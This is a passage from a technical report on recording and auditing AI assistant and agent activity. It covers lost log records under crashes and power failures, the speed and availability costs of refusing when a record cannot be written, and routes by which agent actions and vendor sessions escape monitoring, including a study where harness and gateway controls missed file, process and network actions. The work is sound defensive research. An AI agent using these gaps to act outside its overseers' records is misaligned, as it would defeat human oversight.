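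One of Tracekit's modes acknowledges a call once it has written the record, and the other waits until the record has been flushed to disk. The test killed the program, which cannot reveal a difference between these modes because the operating system keeps running and still writes the data to disk. Ghosh concedes that the test cannot check what happens before a delayed flush. The modes should differ only in a power failure, which the test did not include.

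Shaw's experiment has the same limitation. Killing the database showed that asynchronous commit loses records, presumably because they were still in the database's own memory. But the experiment could not show whether records written under the durable setting had reached the disk or only the operating system's memory.

*NATS 2.12.1* (Kingsbury, 2025) shows that a system can lose messages it has already acknowledged. NATS passes messages between programs, and its JetStream component promises to keep every message it acknowledges. By default, however, JetStream in version 2.12.1 acknowledged messages at once but flushed them to disk only every two minutes. Kingsbury, who runs the database-testing project Jepsen, observed no loss from simple process crashes. Kingsbury then simulated power failures with LazyFS, a file system that can discard everything a program has written but not yet flushed.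 In one run, JetStream lost 131,418 of 930,005 acknowledged messages, about 30 seconds' worth.

A power failure erases about *λu* acknowledged records, where *λ* is their arrival rate and *u* is the time since the last flush. If records are flushed every two minutes and an agent makes two tool calls a second, a failure could erase up to 240 records. A gate that relied on JetStream's default acknowledgement would have allowed all 240 calls, even though its rule required a durable record of each.

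Keeping copies of the log on other machines does not always prevent lost records. Arslan killed the program that writes Janus's log 81,033 times over 72 hours and reports no integrity violations. But in a separate drill, Arslan killed the main copy of the log while it was receiving writes and promoted a second copy in its place. The drill lost one acknowledged write in 40, and the log still verified. Most likely, the write had reached the first copy but not the second. To ensure that records survive the loss of a machine, a gate would have to wait until both copies had received each write.

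Even that is not enough if each machine holds its copy only in memory. Kingsbury found that a JetStream cluster could lose acknowledged messages if one machine's operating system crashed while there were pauses or network delays elsewhere. The crashed machine could restart without the messages it had held only in memory, then form a majority with machines that had never received them.

### When the evidence cannot be saved after the action

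In Shaw's experiment, the system stopped the action when it could not write a record. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) studied a system that writes part of its evidence after the action. Before an agent changes anything, Xu's system reserves an entry in a ledger and marks the action as in progress. It then carries out the action, saves a sealed record of what happened, and marks the action as complete only if that record is safely stored.

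Xu injected ten classes of fault, including crashes at chosen moments, lost responses and errors while saving evidence. A separate database, on the side of the system that the agent was changing, counted the changes that actually occurred. Xu could therefore compare the ledger with what had happened, whereas Shaw's main checker could compare the chain only with what clients had received.

The errors in saving evidence damaged the record most. On both Windows and Linux, 75 of 100 trials with these errors ended with evidence missing and the action still marked as unfinished. In the other 25, Xu made an earlier step of the saving process fail, and the evidence was present.

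An unfinished entry is much more useful to someone reading the ledger than no entry, because it shows which action to investigate. The situation resembles the earlier case in which the utility's assistant closed a work order but the gateway could not store the answer. Recording the intention first prevents an action from going entirely unrecorded, but it cannot guarantee a record of the result.

Xu also tested how to determine, after a crash, whether an action had taken effect. In 100 trials, the crash occurred after the action but before the ledger recorded its completion. No outcomes remained ambiguous when the restarted system could query the target to check whether the change had occurred. Without that check, all 100 did, even though the ledger still held the reservation.

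An investigator could use the same method on Shaw's chain by comparing each recorded "allow" with the payment system's records. The method works less well when the assistant returns information. The maintenance database may show that the assistant searched for overdue pumps, but no other system can show that the contractor read the answer.

Xu built 24 test cases, collected 96 model responses to them, and reused these throughout the 100 trials, so the trials are less varied than 100 separate cases would be. The target was a small database made for the study, and the storage errors were software exceptions, not disk failures. The counts show how this system behaves when it fails at particular points, but give little indication of how often real systems fail at those points. The raw records aren't public.

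### Losing records without a failure

A recorder can also lose entries while every component is working. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a system that keeps its audit ledger in an ordinary text file, with one record per line. When the tests ran one after another, the ledger contained every step they were supposed to record. Jing then had several programs write to it at once:

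| Programs writing at once | Records lost before the fix | Records lost after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 0 |
| 4 | 21.93% | 0 |
| 8 | 31.32% | 0 |

The fix was to lock the file so that only one program could write at a time, to write each record in a single operation, and to flush it to disk before releasing the lock. Shaw's database prevents the same collision by locking the end of the chain while it adds a record. Both locks make writers wait, which is one drawback of keeping a complete log.

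Jing's losses were silent. The ledger also contained 12 damaged lines, which the software that read it skipped without reporting. A recording precondition could fail badly here if the gateway checks only that its own write finished without an error. The gateway could then let an action through while another program's write destroys the record.

Losing records when several people use an assistant at once may be a more common danger than a database crash, because it is ordinary for eight people to do so. Sasidharan and colleagues also found that PayPal's first usage queue lost data during routine events such as shutdowns and disconnections. A company that tested its recorder only by crashing it could miss both problems.

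Jing and Xu also had trouble with the tests themselves. After Jing changed the software, one of the deliberate faults stopped taking effect. This made the share of tests in which the system failed closed appear to fall from 87.5% to 81.2%, though the system was not the cause. The share returned to 87.5% once Jing got the fault working again. In Xu's original experiment, nothing confirmed that responses had been lost or delayed in 500 trials on each platform, so Xu classed those trials as unknown and ran new ones that logged each fault as it happened. A credible test has to record its own faults, because a clean result is uninformative if the fault never occurred.

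### From tool calls to whole sessions

Shaw, Xu, Jing and Arslan measured records of agents' actions, but none measured a replayable recording of a person's session. Some of their findings depend only on the order of events, so they should also apply to session recordings. If the gateway shows the contractor an answer before the recording is durably stored, a crash can erase the recording. If the gateway waits until the recording is stored, a crash can leave a recording of an answer that the contractor never received. A hash chain over the session will still verify if the last few minutes are missing.

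A recording of an undelivered answer could lead a reviewer to blame the wrong person. Suppose the gateway stores an answer that lists pump 7 as overdue for inspection, but the contractor's connection drops before the answer appears. If pump 7 then breaks down, the recording will seem to show that the contractor knew and did nothing. To avoid this, the recording needs a separate entry when the contractor's browser confirms that it has displayed the answer. A missing confirmation would still be ambiguous, because the connection could have dropped after the answer appeared but before the confirmation reached the gateway.

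Shaw's counts should not apply to session recordings. Oathpost writes one compact record per decision in a single database transaction, which either succeeds completely or leaves nothing. A session recording grows for half an hour and may include streamed text, tool calls and video of the screen, so a failure can leave it partly complete. If the text and the audit trail are in separate stores, a crash between the two writes can also leave an entry in the trail that points to missing text.

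Property 1 would have to apply to each piece of a session. If the gateway displays an answer in 40 pieces and the user receives 25 of them before a crash, the recording should contain at least those 25, word for word and in the right order.

*HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating failures of AI agents, would number records separately at five points: calls to the model, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegation of work. If the numbers for model calls skip from 41 to 43, an investigator knows that the record of one model call is missing. The design would also continuously publish fingerprints of the records to an outside log that only accepts additions. Once the fingerprints covering the end of a recording are public, they could reveal that the end is missing. Both measures would suit session recordings, but numbering helps only if the numbers survive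 a crash that erases the records.

### A test that would settle it

The two sides need a direct comparison between a strict gateway, which refuses when it cannot record, and a fail-open gateway, which answers and writes gap markers. Shaw compared fail-closed and fail-open roles, but both used a decision point that records before it answers. Shaw did not measure the more common design that answers first and records in the background. A test on session recordings could combine the best parts of the existing studies:

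1. Simulated users hold thousands of overlapping sessions through each gateway, with the same questions at the same times. Each user's software keeps its own copy of everything it sends and receives.
2. The tools keep their own record of every action, as Xu's target did, so that the checker knows what ran.
3. The testers crash the recorder, fill its whole disk, cut its network, switch to a backup machine, and simulate power failures with a tool such as LazyFS. They log every fault to confirm that it happened.
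4. Clients retry after errors, as real ones do.
5. A checker written by someone other than the gateway's developers compares the users' copies with the recordings, piece by piece.
6. The testers run the checker on deliberately damaged recordings with missing, duplicated, altered and invented entries, to confirm that it catches each kind.

The number of faults tested matters more than the number of sessions. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of power failures cause any data loss, the testers would need about 300 power failures without a loss, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 5%. Simulated power failures are easy enough to run that this is practical.

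For each gateway, the testers would count the answers that reached a user without a full recording, and how many of those also lacked a marker. If the fail-open gateway left a marker for every unrecorded answer, refusal would add only the content of sessions held during outages. If many answers had neither a full recording nor a marker, the case for refusal would be much stronger, provided that the refusing gateway had passed the same power-failure tests.

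## What refusal costs in speed and availability

A strict gate makes every query wait for a durable write, and it stops the assistant while the recorder is down. Beshane and Shaw both measured the wait, but their results seem to conflict on whether the disk causes it.

### Two measurements of the delay

Beshane ran the prototype on an Apple M4 Pro with 2,048-byte prompts and four threads, each sending a new request as soon as it received the previous answer.

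| Before answering, the prototype waits for | Median delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| The policy check only, with no record | 0.001 ms | 1,717,597 |
| A signed record in the operating system's memory | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| A signed record on disk | 16 ms | About 242 |

Forcing each record to disk made the prototype about 112 times slower. Shaw found a far smaller effect. With 16 threads writing to one hash chain, Oathpost's database stored 77 records a second when each write waited for the disk and 96 when it didn't, about a quarter more.

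The disk took a similar time in both cases. In Beshane's tests, the median delay was about 4 ms with one thread, 16 ms with four and 32 ms with eight, while the number of requests per second hardly changed. The prototype writes one record at a time to keep them in order, so with *n* threads and a rate of *R* requests per second, each request takes about

$$\frac{n}{R} = \frac{4}{242} \approx 16.5 \text{ ms}$$

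Writing one record took about 4 ms, nearly all of it for the flush to disk, since writing it without a flush took about 0.03 ms. Most of the 16 ms was therefore spent queueing behind other requests.

In Shaw's system, the flush took about 2.5 ms out of a total of about 13 ms, or 19% of the time. In Beshane's, it took 99%. Operators of a design like Beshane's therefore have a strong incentive to turn the flush off, while those using one like Shaw's would gain little.

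### The ceiling on one chain

Writes to one of Oathpost's chains take turns, because each locks the end of the chain. If each write holds the lock for *L* seconds, the chain can accept at most 1/*L* records a second:

$$\frac{1}{0.013} \approx 77$$

Shaw measured the 77 and worked back to the 13 ms, then estimated what the time went on:

| Part of the locked period | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Flush to disk | 2.5 ms | Difference when writes did not wait for the disk |
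| Four round trips to the database | 4.5 ms | Four times the measured 1.11 ms for one trip |
| The rest, probably preparing and fingerprinting the record | 6.0 ms | Remainder, not timed separately |

More threads do not raise the ceiling, because they only queue for the same lock.

The policy decision point as a whole slows down before it reaches that ceiling. At 20 decisions a second, its median response time was 28 ms, and writing the record took 45% of the server's time (12.9 of 28.6 ms on average). At 80 a second, the average write took 89 ms, mostly because it had to wait for the lock. The highest rate at which 99% of answers arrived within half a second was a median of 58.5 decisions a second across five repetitions. Those repetitions ranged from 19.4 to 63.9, so the median is only a rough estimate, even for Shaw's own laptop.

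A rate of 58.5 records a second is plenty for people typing questions. If each query needs three records (the question, the database search and the answer), one chain could serve about 1,170 people who each send a query a minute. Recordings of whole sessions would contain more text than Shaw's compact records and probably take longer to write, but the utility would still have spare capacity. A large company might need more than one chain could handle. At PayPal, a single workload has peaked at 60,000 requests a minute, or 1,000 a second, according to Sasidharan and colleagues. That is about 17 times the rate Shaw's chain could take.

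### When the database is slow

A slow database lowers the ceiling sharply, because the write makes its four round trips while it holds the lock. If each trip takes *d* seconds longer, the ceiling becomes

$$\frac{1}{0.013 + 4d}$$

Shaw slowed the connection on purpose while clients sent 30 requests a second:

| Added to each round trip | Ceiling from the formula | Measured decisions per second |
|---|---|---|
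| 3 ms | 40 | Not tested |
| 100 ms | 2.4 | 1.09 |
| 500 ms | 0.5 | 0.12 |

The measured rates are lower partly because the formula leaves out the commit at the end of each write, and partly because of time limits. With 500 ms added, one write holds the lock for at least two seconds, and the database gives up on a waiting write after two seconds.

With 100 ms added, about 88% of the requests sent during the slowdown got no decision, although the database was working throughout. An organisation that counts only crashes will underestimate how often a strict gate refuses. The 3 ms case could arise without a fault, simply from putting the gateway and its database in separate data centres.

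### Refusing is cheap and recording is not

Xu compared four versions of an agent system by how many actions each completed per second when nothing was failing. The comparison helps separate how much refusing slows the system from how much keeping records does.

| Version | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-open, no durable records | 20.57 | 318.81 |
| Refuses unauthorised actions, no durable records | 21.50 | 319.16 |
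| Also keeps durable permissions and an ordinary log | 11.65 | 163.21 |
| Full version, with a ledger, recovery checks and sealed evidence | 3.00 | 41.94 |

The refusal rule had no measurable effect on speed. Durable permissions and logging halved the speed, and the full version ran at about one-seventh of the fail-open rate. In these tests the system refused actions for lack of permission, not for lack of a record, but checking whether a write succeeded should take just as little time.

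The one-seventh figure overstates the effect of a recording precondition, because the full version also prevents repeated actions and determines what had happened before a crash. Xu did not time these parts separately. On the Windows machine, which wrote to an external USB drive, the full version's median delay was 91 ms longer than the fail-open version's, and its 95th percentile was 1.32 seconds longer. A user would probably not notice the first difference but would notice the second. Each action also took up about 10 kilobytes more storage, so an agent that acts twice a second would fill about another 1.8 gigabytes a day.

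### Ways to lower the cost

A remedy keeps the guarantee if no answer leaves before its record is on disk. Switching off the wait for the disk doesn't meet this condition, as Shaw's crashes showed. It also raised the decision point's overall sustained throughput only slightly, from 58.5 to 59.6 decisions a second.

A shared flush, also called group commit, passes the test. The system stores several records with one flush and sends their answers only after it finishes. PostgreSQL has a setting that briefly delays a flush because other transactions may be able to join it. *Asynchronous Commit*, a page of the PostgreSQL manual, classes this as a synchronous method. The database firm CYBERTEC confirms that it cannot lose committed transactions, because each commit still waits for the flush.

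The setting alone would not help Oathpost, because the lock lets only one write per chain reach the flush at a time. The system would have to release the lock after adding a record and hold the answer back until the shared flush finished. Shaw proposes this, and also proposes doing all the locked work in a single round trip, by moving it into a function inside the database. Neither change has been measured, but the breakdown of the 13 ms allows an estimate:

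| Change | Records per second | Keeps the guarantee? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77 (measured) | Yes |
| Don't wait for the disk | 96 (measured) | No |
| Shared flush outside the lock | About 95 | Yes |
| One round trip instead of four | About 103 | Yes |
| Shared flush and one round trip | About 140 | Yes |
| Sixteen separate chains | 215 in total (measured) | Yes, for each chain |

The shared flush would increase throughput as much as the unsafe setting, without losing records. Using a single round trip would help more when the database is far away. With 3 ms added to each trip, it would raise the ceiling from about 40 records a second to about 79.

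Sharing flushes should help much more in Beshane's prototype, where flushing is nearly all of the work. Arslan's Janus already shares flushes, and it wrote 195,393 records a second with 256 programs sending at once, though on a virtual disk that may have confirmed writes too early. When actions had to wait for a decision as well as a record, Janus added a median delay of 5.39 ms with one action at a time and 65.90 ms per action with 256 at once. Arslan traced most of the delay under heavy load to updating the index used to make decisions, so a faster disk would not have removed it.

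Separate chains increase speed because each has its own lock. Oathpost gives every customer organisation its own chain, and four customers together completed about 3.1 times as many decisions as one customer alone. Beshane's prototype spreads its records over several files but still uses a single lock to assign the numbers, so the split doesn't raise its speed. Separate chains don't show the order of events across chains. Shaw suggests joining them periodically under one shared fingerprint, which makes verification more complicated.

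### Compared with the time a model takes

A chat model takes far longer to answer than a recorder takes to write. Two writes, one for the question and one for the answer, take 26 ms on Shaw's laptop at light load. The table compares this with the time each model takes to start answering. The figure for GPT-6.1 Sol comes from the research group Epoch AI, which used prompts of about 50,000 tokens (word fragments) with reasoning turned off. The others come from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*.

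| Model | Time to the first piece of the answer | 26 ms as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Celeris-1 | 0.69 s | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1.95 s | 1.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.34 s | 1.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 145 s | 0.02% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 198 s | 0.01% |

No contractor would notice a 26 ms delay. A gateway that holds back the whole answer until it is stored causes a much longer one, because the contractor cannot read the answer as the model generates it. If the model starts answering after two seconds and finishes after 20, the contractor waits 18 seconds longer to see any text.

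Storing each piece before displaying it avoids that wait but requires many more writes. At four pieces a second for each reader, 19 people reading at once would use up the capacity of a chain that accepts 77 records a second. The utility could give each session its own chain, which suits session recordings because a reviewer normally replays one session at a time. The sessions would still share a disk and a processor. Sixteen chains on Shaw's laptop accepted a total of 215 records a second, enough for about 53 readers.

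Agents write records more often. The fastest one in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, GPT-6 Luna on its low setting, takes 0.6 minutes (36 seconds) per task. Suppose it makes 50 tool calls in that time, with a record before and after each. At 13 ms a record, the writes add 1.3 seconds, or just under 4%. But about 28 such agents would produce 77 records a second, the most one chain can take. With more agents than that, some would have to wait or be refused. Recording first therefore mainly limits how many agents can share a log.

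In Arslan's lending test, which used a real model, Janus took a median of 111 ms per loan application in the first set of runs, and the model took 1,351 ms. Janus therefore added about 8% to the model's time, for a workflow with several recorded steps.

### The arithmetic of availability

In AWS's *Availability with dependencies*, Amazon's cloud business distinguishes hard dependencies, which a service cannot work without, from soft ones, whose failure it can tolerate for a while. A recording precondition turns the recorder from a soft dependency into a hard one. To estimate how often a service will be up, one multiplies the availability of everything it cannot do without. If the model and the recorder are each up 99.9% of the time and fail independently,

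$$0.999 \times 0.999 \approx 0.998$$

The assistant would be unavailable for about 17.5 hours a year instead of 8.8. If the utility's staff send 4,000 queries a week, spread evenly, the assistant would refuse about 208 more queries a year because of the precondition, or one in a thousand. Real outages are less even, and a single eight-hour failure on the day of a burst main would matter more than 208 scattered refusals.

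Assuming independence barely changes the upper figure, because two sets of 8.8 hours cannot add up to more than 17.5. If the model and the recorder tend to fail together, for instance because they share a data centre, the total is lower. The 99.9% is also only an assumption. AWS cautions that such calculations give a rough order of magnitude, since components often do better than their stated targets.

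Engineers can buy back most of the lost hours. Google uses a rule of thumb that a critical dependency should have one more nine than the service that relies on it, which here means a recorder that is up 99.99% of the time. Spare recorders also help, but the result depends on how many of them must confirm a write. This table assumes a model that is up 99.9% of the time and recorders that fail independently:

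| Recorders | Hours a year without answers |
|---|---|
| One, up 99.9% | 17.5 |
| One, up 99.99% | 9.6 |
| Two, up 99.9% each, either may confirm | 8.8 |
| Two, up 99.9% each, both must confirm | 26.3 |
| Three, up 99.9% each, any two must confirm | 8.8 |

Requiring two recorders to both confirm protects a record against the loss of one machine, but it makes refusals more common than with a single recorder. Requiring any two of three recorders to confirm gives the same protection while barely reducing availability. The assumption that recorders fail independently matters more with this arrangement, because a faulty update or a shared storage limit could stop all three at once.

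The total also depends on how quickly the gate recovers. In Shaw's tests, normal service returned a median of one second after each fault ended, and five seconds at worst, so refusals lasted about as long as the faults. Beshane's prototype, which stops after a failed write, took 0.67 seconds to reopen and check a log of 100,000 records, and the time was roughly proportional to the number of records. At that rate, a year's log from an agent that acts twice a second would take about seven minutes to open, unless the operator had moved older records elsewhere.

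## Which sessions are never recorded, including vendor sessions

Even a gateway that never loses a record cannot record sessions that bypass it, as in the earlier example of the eight engineers with a command-line tool.

Five kinds of session commonly escape:

| Gap | Example at the utility | Record that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct programming access | An engineer's script sends questions straight to the AI provider | The provider's bill, split by access key |
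| AI features inside purchased software | A whiteboard program summarises a meeting about pump failures | The software supplier's usage reports |
| Personal accounts | An employee asks a chatbot on a phone about an alarm code | Often none that the utility holds |
| Background agents | A scheduled agent checks sensor readings every night | The scheduler's list of jobs |
| Vendor sessions | A supplier's technician connects remotely to repair the maintenance database | The remote-access system's list of connections |

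Scripts and background agents use access keys instead of signing in, so a list of sign-ins won't include them. The utility also has to define a session for programs that never sign out. It can count each scheduled run as one session.

The supplier of purchased software decides what the product reports. Miro, an online whiteboard, can send prompts and answers from its AI features to a customer's log in Microsoft Purview, a product for tracking and protecting company data. It does this for users who sign in through the customer's Microsoft account system. A contractor who joins the same board from another company's account would presumably leave no record in that log.

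Agents can reach the recording product Oathpost through its client library, a gateway or a proxy for outgoing traffic, but Shaw tested only the library. If a programmer forgets to wrap a tool in the library, calls to that tool never reach the decision point.

### Agents' actions that no control checked

The most direct measurement of such gaps covers AI agents' actions rather than people's sessions. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) ran a fixed set of 15 actions through a real harness, the software that runs an AI agent and calls its tools. Seven were tool calls, and the other eight wrote files, started programs, opened network connections directly or accessed credentials. A sensor in the operating system's kernel, the core through which programs reach files and networks, recorded what took effect. They then compared the sensor's record with the decisions each security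 control had logged.

| Where the control sat | Result |
|---|---|
| Gateway in front of the agent | Checked only the tool calls sent over the web |
| The same gateway, with direct network access blocked | Checked the same calls; the block also stopped two direct connections |
| Gateway that also carried calls to local tools | Checked all seven tool calls |
| The harness's own permission checks plus a gateway | Checked all seven tool calls; the other eight actions ran unchecked |
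| Operating-system kernel | Checked seven of the other eight actions; none of the tool calls |

Adding a gateway to the harness's own checks covered no additional actions, because both sat on the same route. It only gave the controls more detail about each tool call. A kernel control complements the harness's checks much better. Judging by the separate runs, the two together would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, missing only one network message of a kind that the kernel product did not yet monitor.

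Kernel records contain little that a reviewer could replay. They show that a program opened a file, but not the tool's name, the session or the question that led to it. The utility could use them to count an agent's actions but not to reconstruct the conversation.

The researchers chose the mix of actions, so eight unchecked out of 15 doesn't show that half of what agents do goes unchecked. They identified 15 possible routes for an action but tested only four. Their conclusion that background processes and jobs handed to a scheduler escape every control outside the kernel comes from analysing the designs. A "checked" action passed through a control, but the control may still have made the wrong decision. The finding should apply to session recorders in one respect, because a recorder at the same point as a control receives the same traffic.

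Before each run, Toyoda and colleagues sent an action that the control had to refuse, and started only once the refusal appeared in the log. This precaution would suit any organisation. Each month, the utility could send a harmless test query through every route it knows about and check that it was recorded. This would catch a known route whose recorder has stopped working, but not a route that nobody has listed.

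### AI activity without the prompt text

A log can also include a session but none of its words. Purview lists employees' use of AI as "AI interaction" events, and Microsoft documents several conditions in which such an event appears without some or all of the text:

| Condition | Missing text |
|---|---|
| The user has no mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service | Prompt and answer |
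| The event concerns notes generated by Microsoft's Facilitator | Prompt and answer |
| The collection policy, which sets what Purview gathers, does not have content capture selected | Prompt and answer |
| The user reached an AI app that the company doesn't manage through the Edge browser | Answer |

The mailbox condition could matter for contractors, who may have an account with the utility but no mailbox there. The policy condition is easy to overlook. One of Microsoft's ready-made policies, which detects sensitive information sent to AI over the network, leaves content capture off until an administrator edits the policy.

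Purview also gets its events from two separate sources. In a reply to a customer on Microsoft's support site, Kudipudi (2026) explains that events from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, come from the general audit log. Events from other companies' AI apps need an active collection policy with content capture. So an administrator who sees Copilot prompts arriving can't infer that prompts from other apps are arriving too.

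CloudAppEvents, a table that security staff use to search for suspicious activity, records the time, user, app and type of action, but not the prompts or answers. Microsoft lists this as a known gap and directs readers to Purview for more.

Microsoft doesn't publish how often text is missing. A recording precondition that treats any Purview event as proof of a recording would wrongly accept a session that had left only an audit trail.

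### Searches missing from the FBI's query log

The clearest official finding of searches missing from a log comes from outside AI. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. The FBI may search these communications using an American's name or phone number, but it must record each search. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), each record must include the search term, the date, who ran the search and a written justification.

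Since 2014, one of the FBI's main systems has included a "participants filter". After running a search, an analyst could pick someone from a list of people who had been in contact with surveillance targets, and the system would show that person's messages. The FBI regarded this as sorting results it already had, so the system didn't log each use or require a justification.

Justice Department staff noticed the filter in August 2024, while reviewing an FBI field office. In February 2025 they concluded that each use of it ran a new search. The FBI switched the filter off that month and later restored a version that logs every use. The federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reports that nobody can now determine how often analysts used the original version.

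The department had been auditing every search that the FBI labelled as concerning an American since April 2024. In the first year, it found that 127 of 9,089 searches broke the rules, a compliance rate of 98.6%. The old filter was available for about ten months of that year, and neither number includes any unlogged searches made with it.

PCLOB thinks the privacy risk was probably minimal, because the filter nearly always showed messages that the original search had already returned. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, which argues for requiring warrants, objects that the official totals of 5,518 searches in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025 leave out an unknown number. Both points can be true, but the board inferred the likely harm from the filter's design, and no records exist to test that inference. The department found no positive evidence of improper searches through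 the filter, but without those records this is only mildly reassuring.

The problem may extend beyond one system. The American Prospect (2026) reported in May, citing the Times, that the surveillance court had ordered intelligence agencies to re-engineer their filter tools. The court's opinion was still classified. The Brennan Center, which also wants a warrant requirement, argues that abuses through these tools are probably going undetected.

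The FBI's system logged every query but didn't count using a filter as one, so filter use went unrecorded. AI assistants have similar features. If the utility's assistant has a "show details" button that runs another database search, someone has to decide whether pressing it is a query. If they decided it wasn't, the gate would work as designed and still let those searches through unrecorded.

### Measures and their formulas

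To find out how much is missing, the utility needs a list of sessions from somewhere other than the recorder. Let *s* be the number of sessions on that list, *r* the number of recordings, and *m* the number of sessions that match a recording. Assuming one recording per session, the basic measures are:

| Measure | Formula | Problem it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Session coverage | *m* / *s* | Whole sessions without a recording |
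| Share of time recorded | Recorded minutes / all session minutes | A recorder that starts late or stops early |
| Share of events recorded | Recorded events / all events | Tool calls missing from otherwise recorded sessions |
| Share of records with all required fields | Full records / *r* | Recordings without the prompt, the user or the time |
| Unmatched sessions | *s* − *m* | Sessions that bypassed the recorder or that it lost |
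| Unmatched recordings | *r* − *m* | An incomplete list of sessions, a wrong account or a false entry |

Session coverage calculated this way mixes coverage in the strict sense with completeness, because a session can lack a recording for either reason. The utility can separate them if it also knows *g*, the number of listed sessions that reached a recording point:

$$\frac{m}{s} = \frac{g}{s} \times \frac{m}{g}$$

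The fraction *g*/*s* is coverage proper, and *m*/*g* is the completeness discussed earlier. A recording precondition acts only on *m*/*g*.

The field measure needs a fixed list of required fields, such as the four in the FBI's rules. A field can also be present but wrong, which is a failure of fidelity. Justice Department reviewers checked searches that FBI staff had labelled as searches for foreigners and found that 66 of them, or 0.6%, were for Americans. A check for empty fields would have missed all 66 errors, 37 of which came from one person relying on outdated guidance.

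### Where the total has to come from

If the recorder also supplies the list of sessions, measured session coverage is always 100%, because a session it missed is absent from both the recorded count and the total. Zhao notes that no field in a log reveals an event that nobody recorded. The total must come from a system that every session has to use, whether or not it is recorded.

Sign-in records suit people who use company accounts. They miss sessions that use access keys or personal accounts, and they may show only one sign-in for a day with several sessions.

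Network records show connections from the utility's offices to AI providers, including some from unapproved tools, but they miss phones on mobile data and AI features that run on a software supplier's own servers. The monitoring product described in Cato Networks' *AI Security for End Users* shows prompts sent to "supported and enabled" AI applications, so a new chatbot may not appear until someone adds it.

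Billing records are useful for finding scripts and background agents, because providers charge for each API key's use. The records usually show how much text was processed rather than individual sessions, and the bill for a software subscription that includes AI features may not list their use separately.

An independent list must also show which traffic came from the AI system. In an example Zhao constructs, a firm checks its AI agent's emails against the log of the mail gateway that all outgoing email passes through. The log doesn't record which program sent each message, so the firm can't tell whether the agent sent one of the emails. Zhao recommends adding that field. The utility's database has the same problem if staff and the assistant search it under one account.

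Combining the lists helps because each includes some of the sessions the others miss. But even if two records match perfectly, an action may have bypassed both, as Zhao acknowledges. The utility can therefore calculate what share of the sessions it knows about were recorded, but not what share of all sessions were.

The unmatched entries seem to offer a way round this. If the recorder and the independent list missed sessions at random and independently of each other, the number missing from both would be about

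$$\frac{(s - m)(r - m)}{m}$$

With 1,000 listed sessions, 950 recordings and 940 matches, the formula gives 60 × 10 / 940, or less than one session. But the assumption usually fails. A chatbot on an employee's phone bypasses both the gateway and the sign-in system, so the true number could be far higher. The formula is useful mainly as a lower estimate.

### How 94% can hide 46%

Suppose that in one month the utility's sign-in and remote-access records list 900 sessions by its own staff and software and 100 by vendors.

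| Group | Sessions | Recorded | Session coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 900 | 894 | 99.3% |
| Vendor | 100 | 46 | 46% |
| All | 1,000 | 940 | 94% |

The overall figure is an average weighted by the size of each group:

$$0.9 \times 0.993 + 0.1 \times 0.46 \approx 0.94$$

Vendors account for 10% of sessions but 54 of the 60 that were not recorded. A vendor session is 81 times as likely as an internal one to go unrecorded. If the utility recorded no vendor sessions, its overall coverage would still be 89.4%, so a manager with a target of 90% for all sessions could almost ignore vendors. The utility therefore needs a separate target for each group.

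The choice of measure also changes the result. Suppose each internal session lasts ten minutes, each vendor session lasts two hours, and both kinds involve five tool calls per session. The one exception is an unrecorded internal session in which a background agent runs for an hour and makes two calls a second, or 7,200 in total.

| Measure | Recorded | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 940 | 1,000 | 94% |
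| Minutes | 14,460 | 21,050 | 69% |
| Tool calls | 4,700 | 12,195 | 39% |

None of these shares is the single correct measure. The share of time depends on how long vendors stay connected, while a single busy program dominates the share of tool calls. Similarly, PCLOB reports that the FBI logged about 3.2 million searches for Americans in the first half of 2021, almost all of them from several large batches by one user. An organisation that publishes only one measure should explain why it chose that one.

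Suppose 50 of the 100 vendor sessions reached a recording point and the recorder lost four of them. Coverage is then 50%, and completeness is 46 out of 50, or 92%. A strict recording requirement would have prevented the four losses by refusing or stopping those sessions, but it would have had no effect on the 50 that never reached a recording point.

### Who holds the recorder in a vendor session

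In a vendor session, an outside supplier's staff or software uses or services the system. When the maintenance contractor asks the utility's assistant about pumps, the session passes through the gateway like any other. Recording is harder when a supplier's technician services the assistant itself or the database behind it, because that work often requires administrator access, which may not go through the gateway.

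The utility can hold the recorder by making suppliers connect through its own remote-access system. Cyolo's *Session Recordings & Session Intelligence* describes such a product, for which the content of a recording depends on how the technician connects:

| Type of connection | What the recording contains |
|---|---|
| RDP (remote control of a Windows desktop) | Screen, all keystrokes and mouse movements |
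| VNC (remote control of a screen) | One display, no keystrokes |
| SSH (encrypted text commands) | Searchable text |
| Telnet (an older text connection) | No keystrokes |

All four count as recorded sessions, although a reviewer could search the text of an SSH session for a command but would have to watch a VNC recording from start to finish. The recording also wouldn't include a second display the technician had open over VNC. The utility should therefore calculate the share of records with all required fields for each connection type.

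Sometimes the supplier controls the recording instead, as when the connection runs through its own support software. The utility then depends on the supplier for evidence. If the technician deleted the inspection date for pump 7 by mistake, the supplier would have the only recording of it.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the mandatory security standards for the power grid, known as CIP standards. They don't apply to a water utility, but they deal with the same kind of vendor access. CIP-003-9 covers systems in the lowest of three impact categories. It took effect on 1 April 2026 and added a section on vendors' remote access, according to *The Lighthouse*, published by ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that oversee the standards.

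The new section grew out of a resolution by NERC's board, which wanted policies for detecting malicious communications, determining when vendors' remote sessions begin, and disabling vendors' access when necessary (NERC, 2022). NERC's *Technical Rationale for CIP-003-X* (2022) explains the section's three matching parts, which cover determining vendor access (6.1), disabling it (6.2), and detecting malicious communications (6.3).

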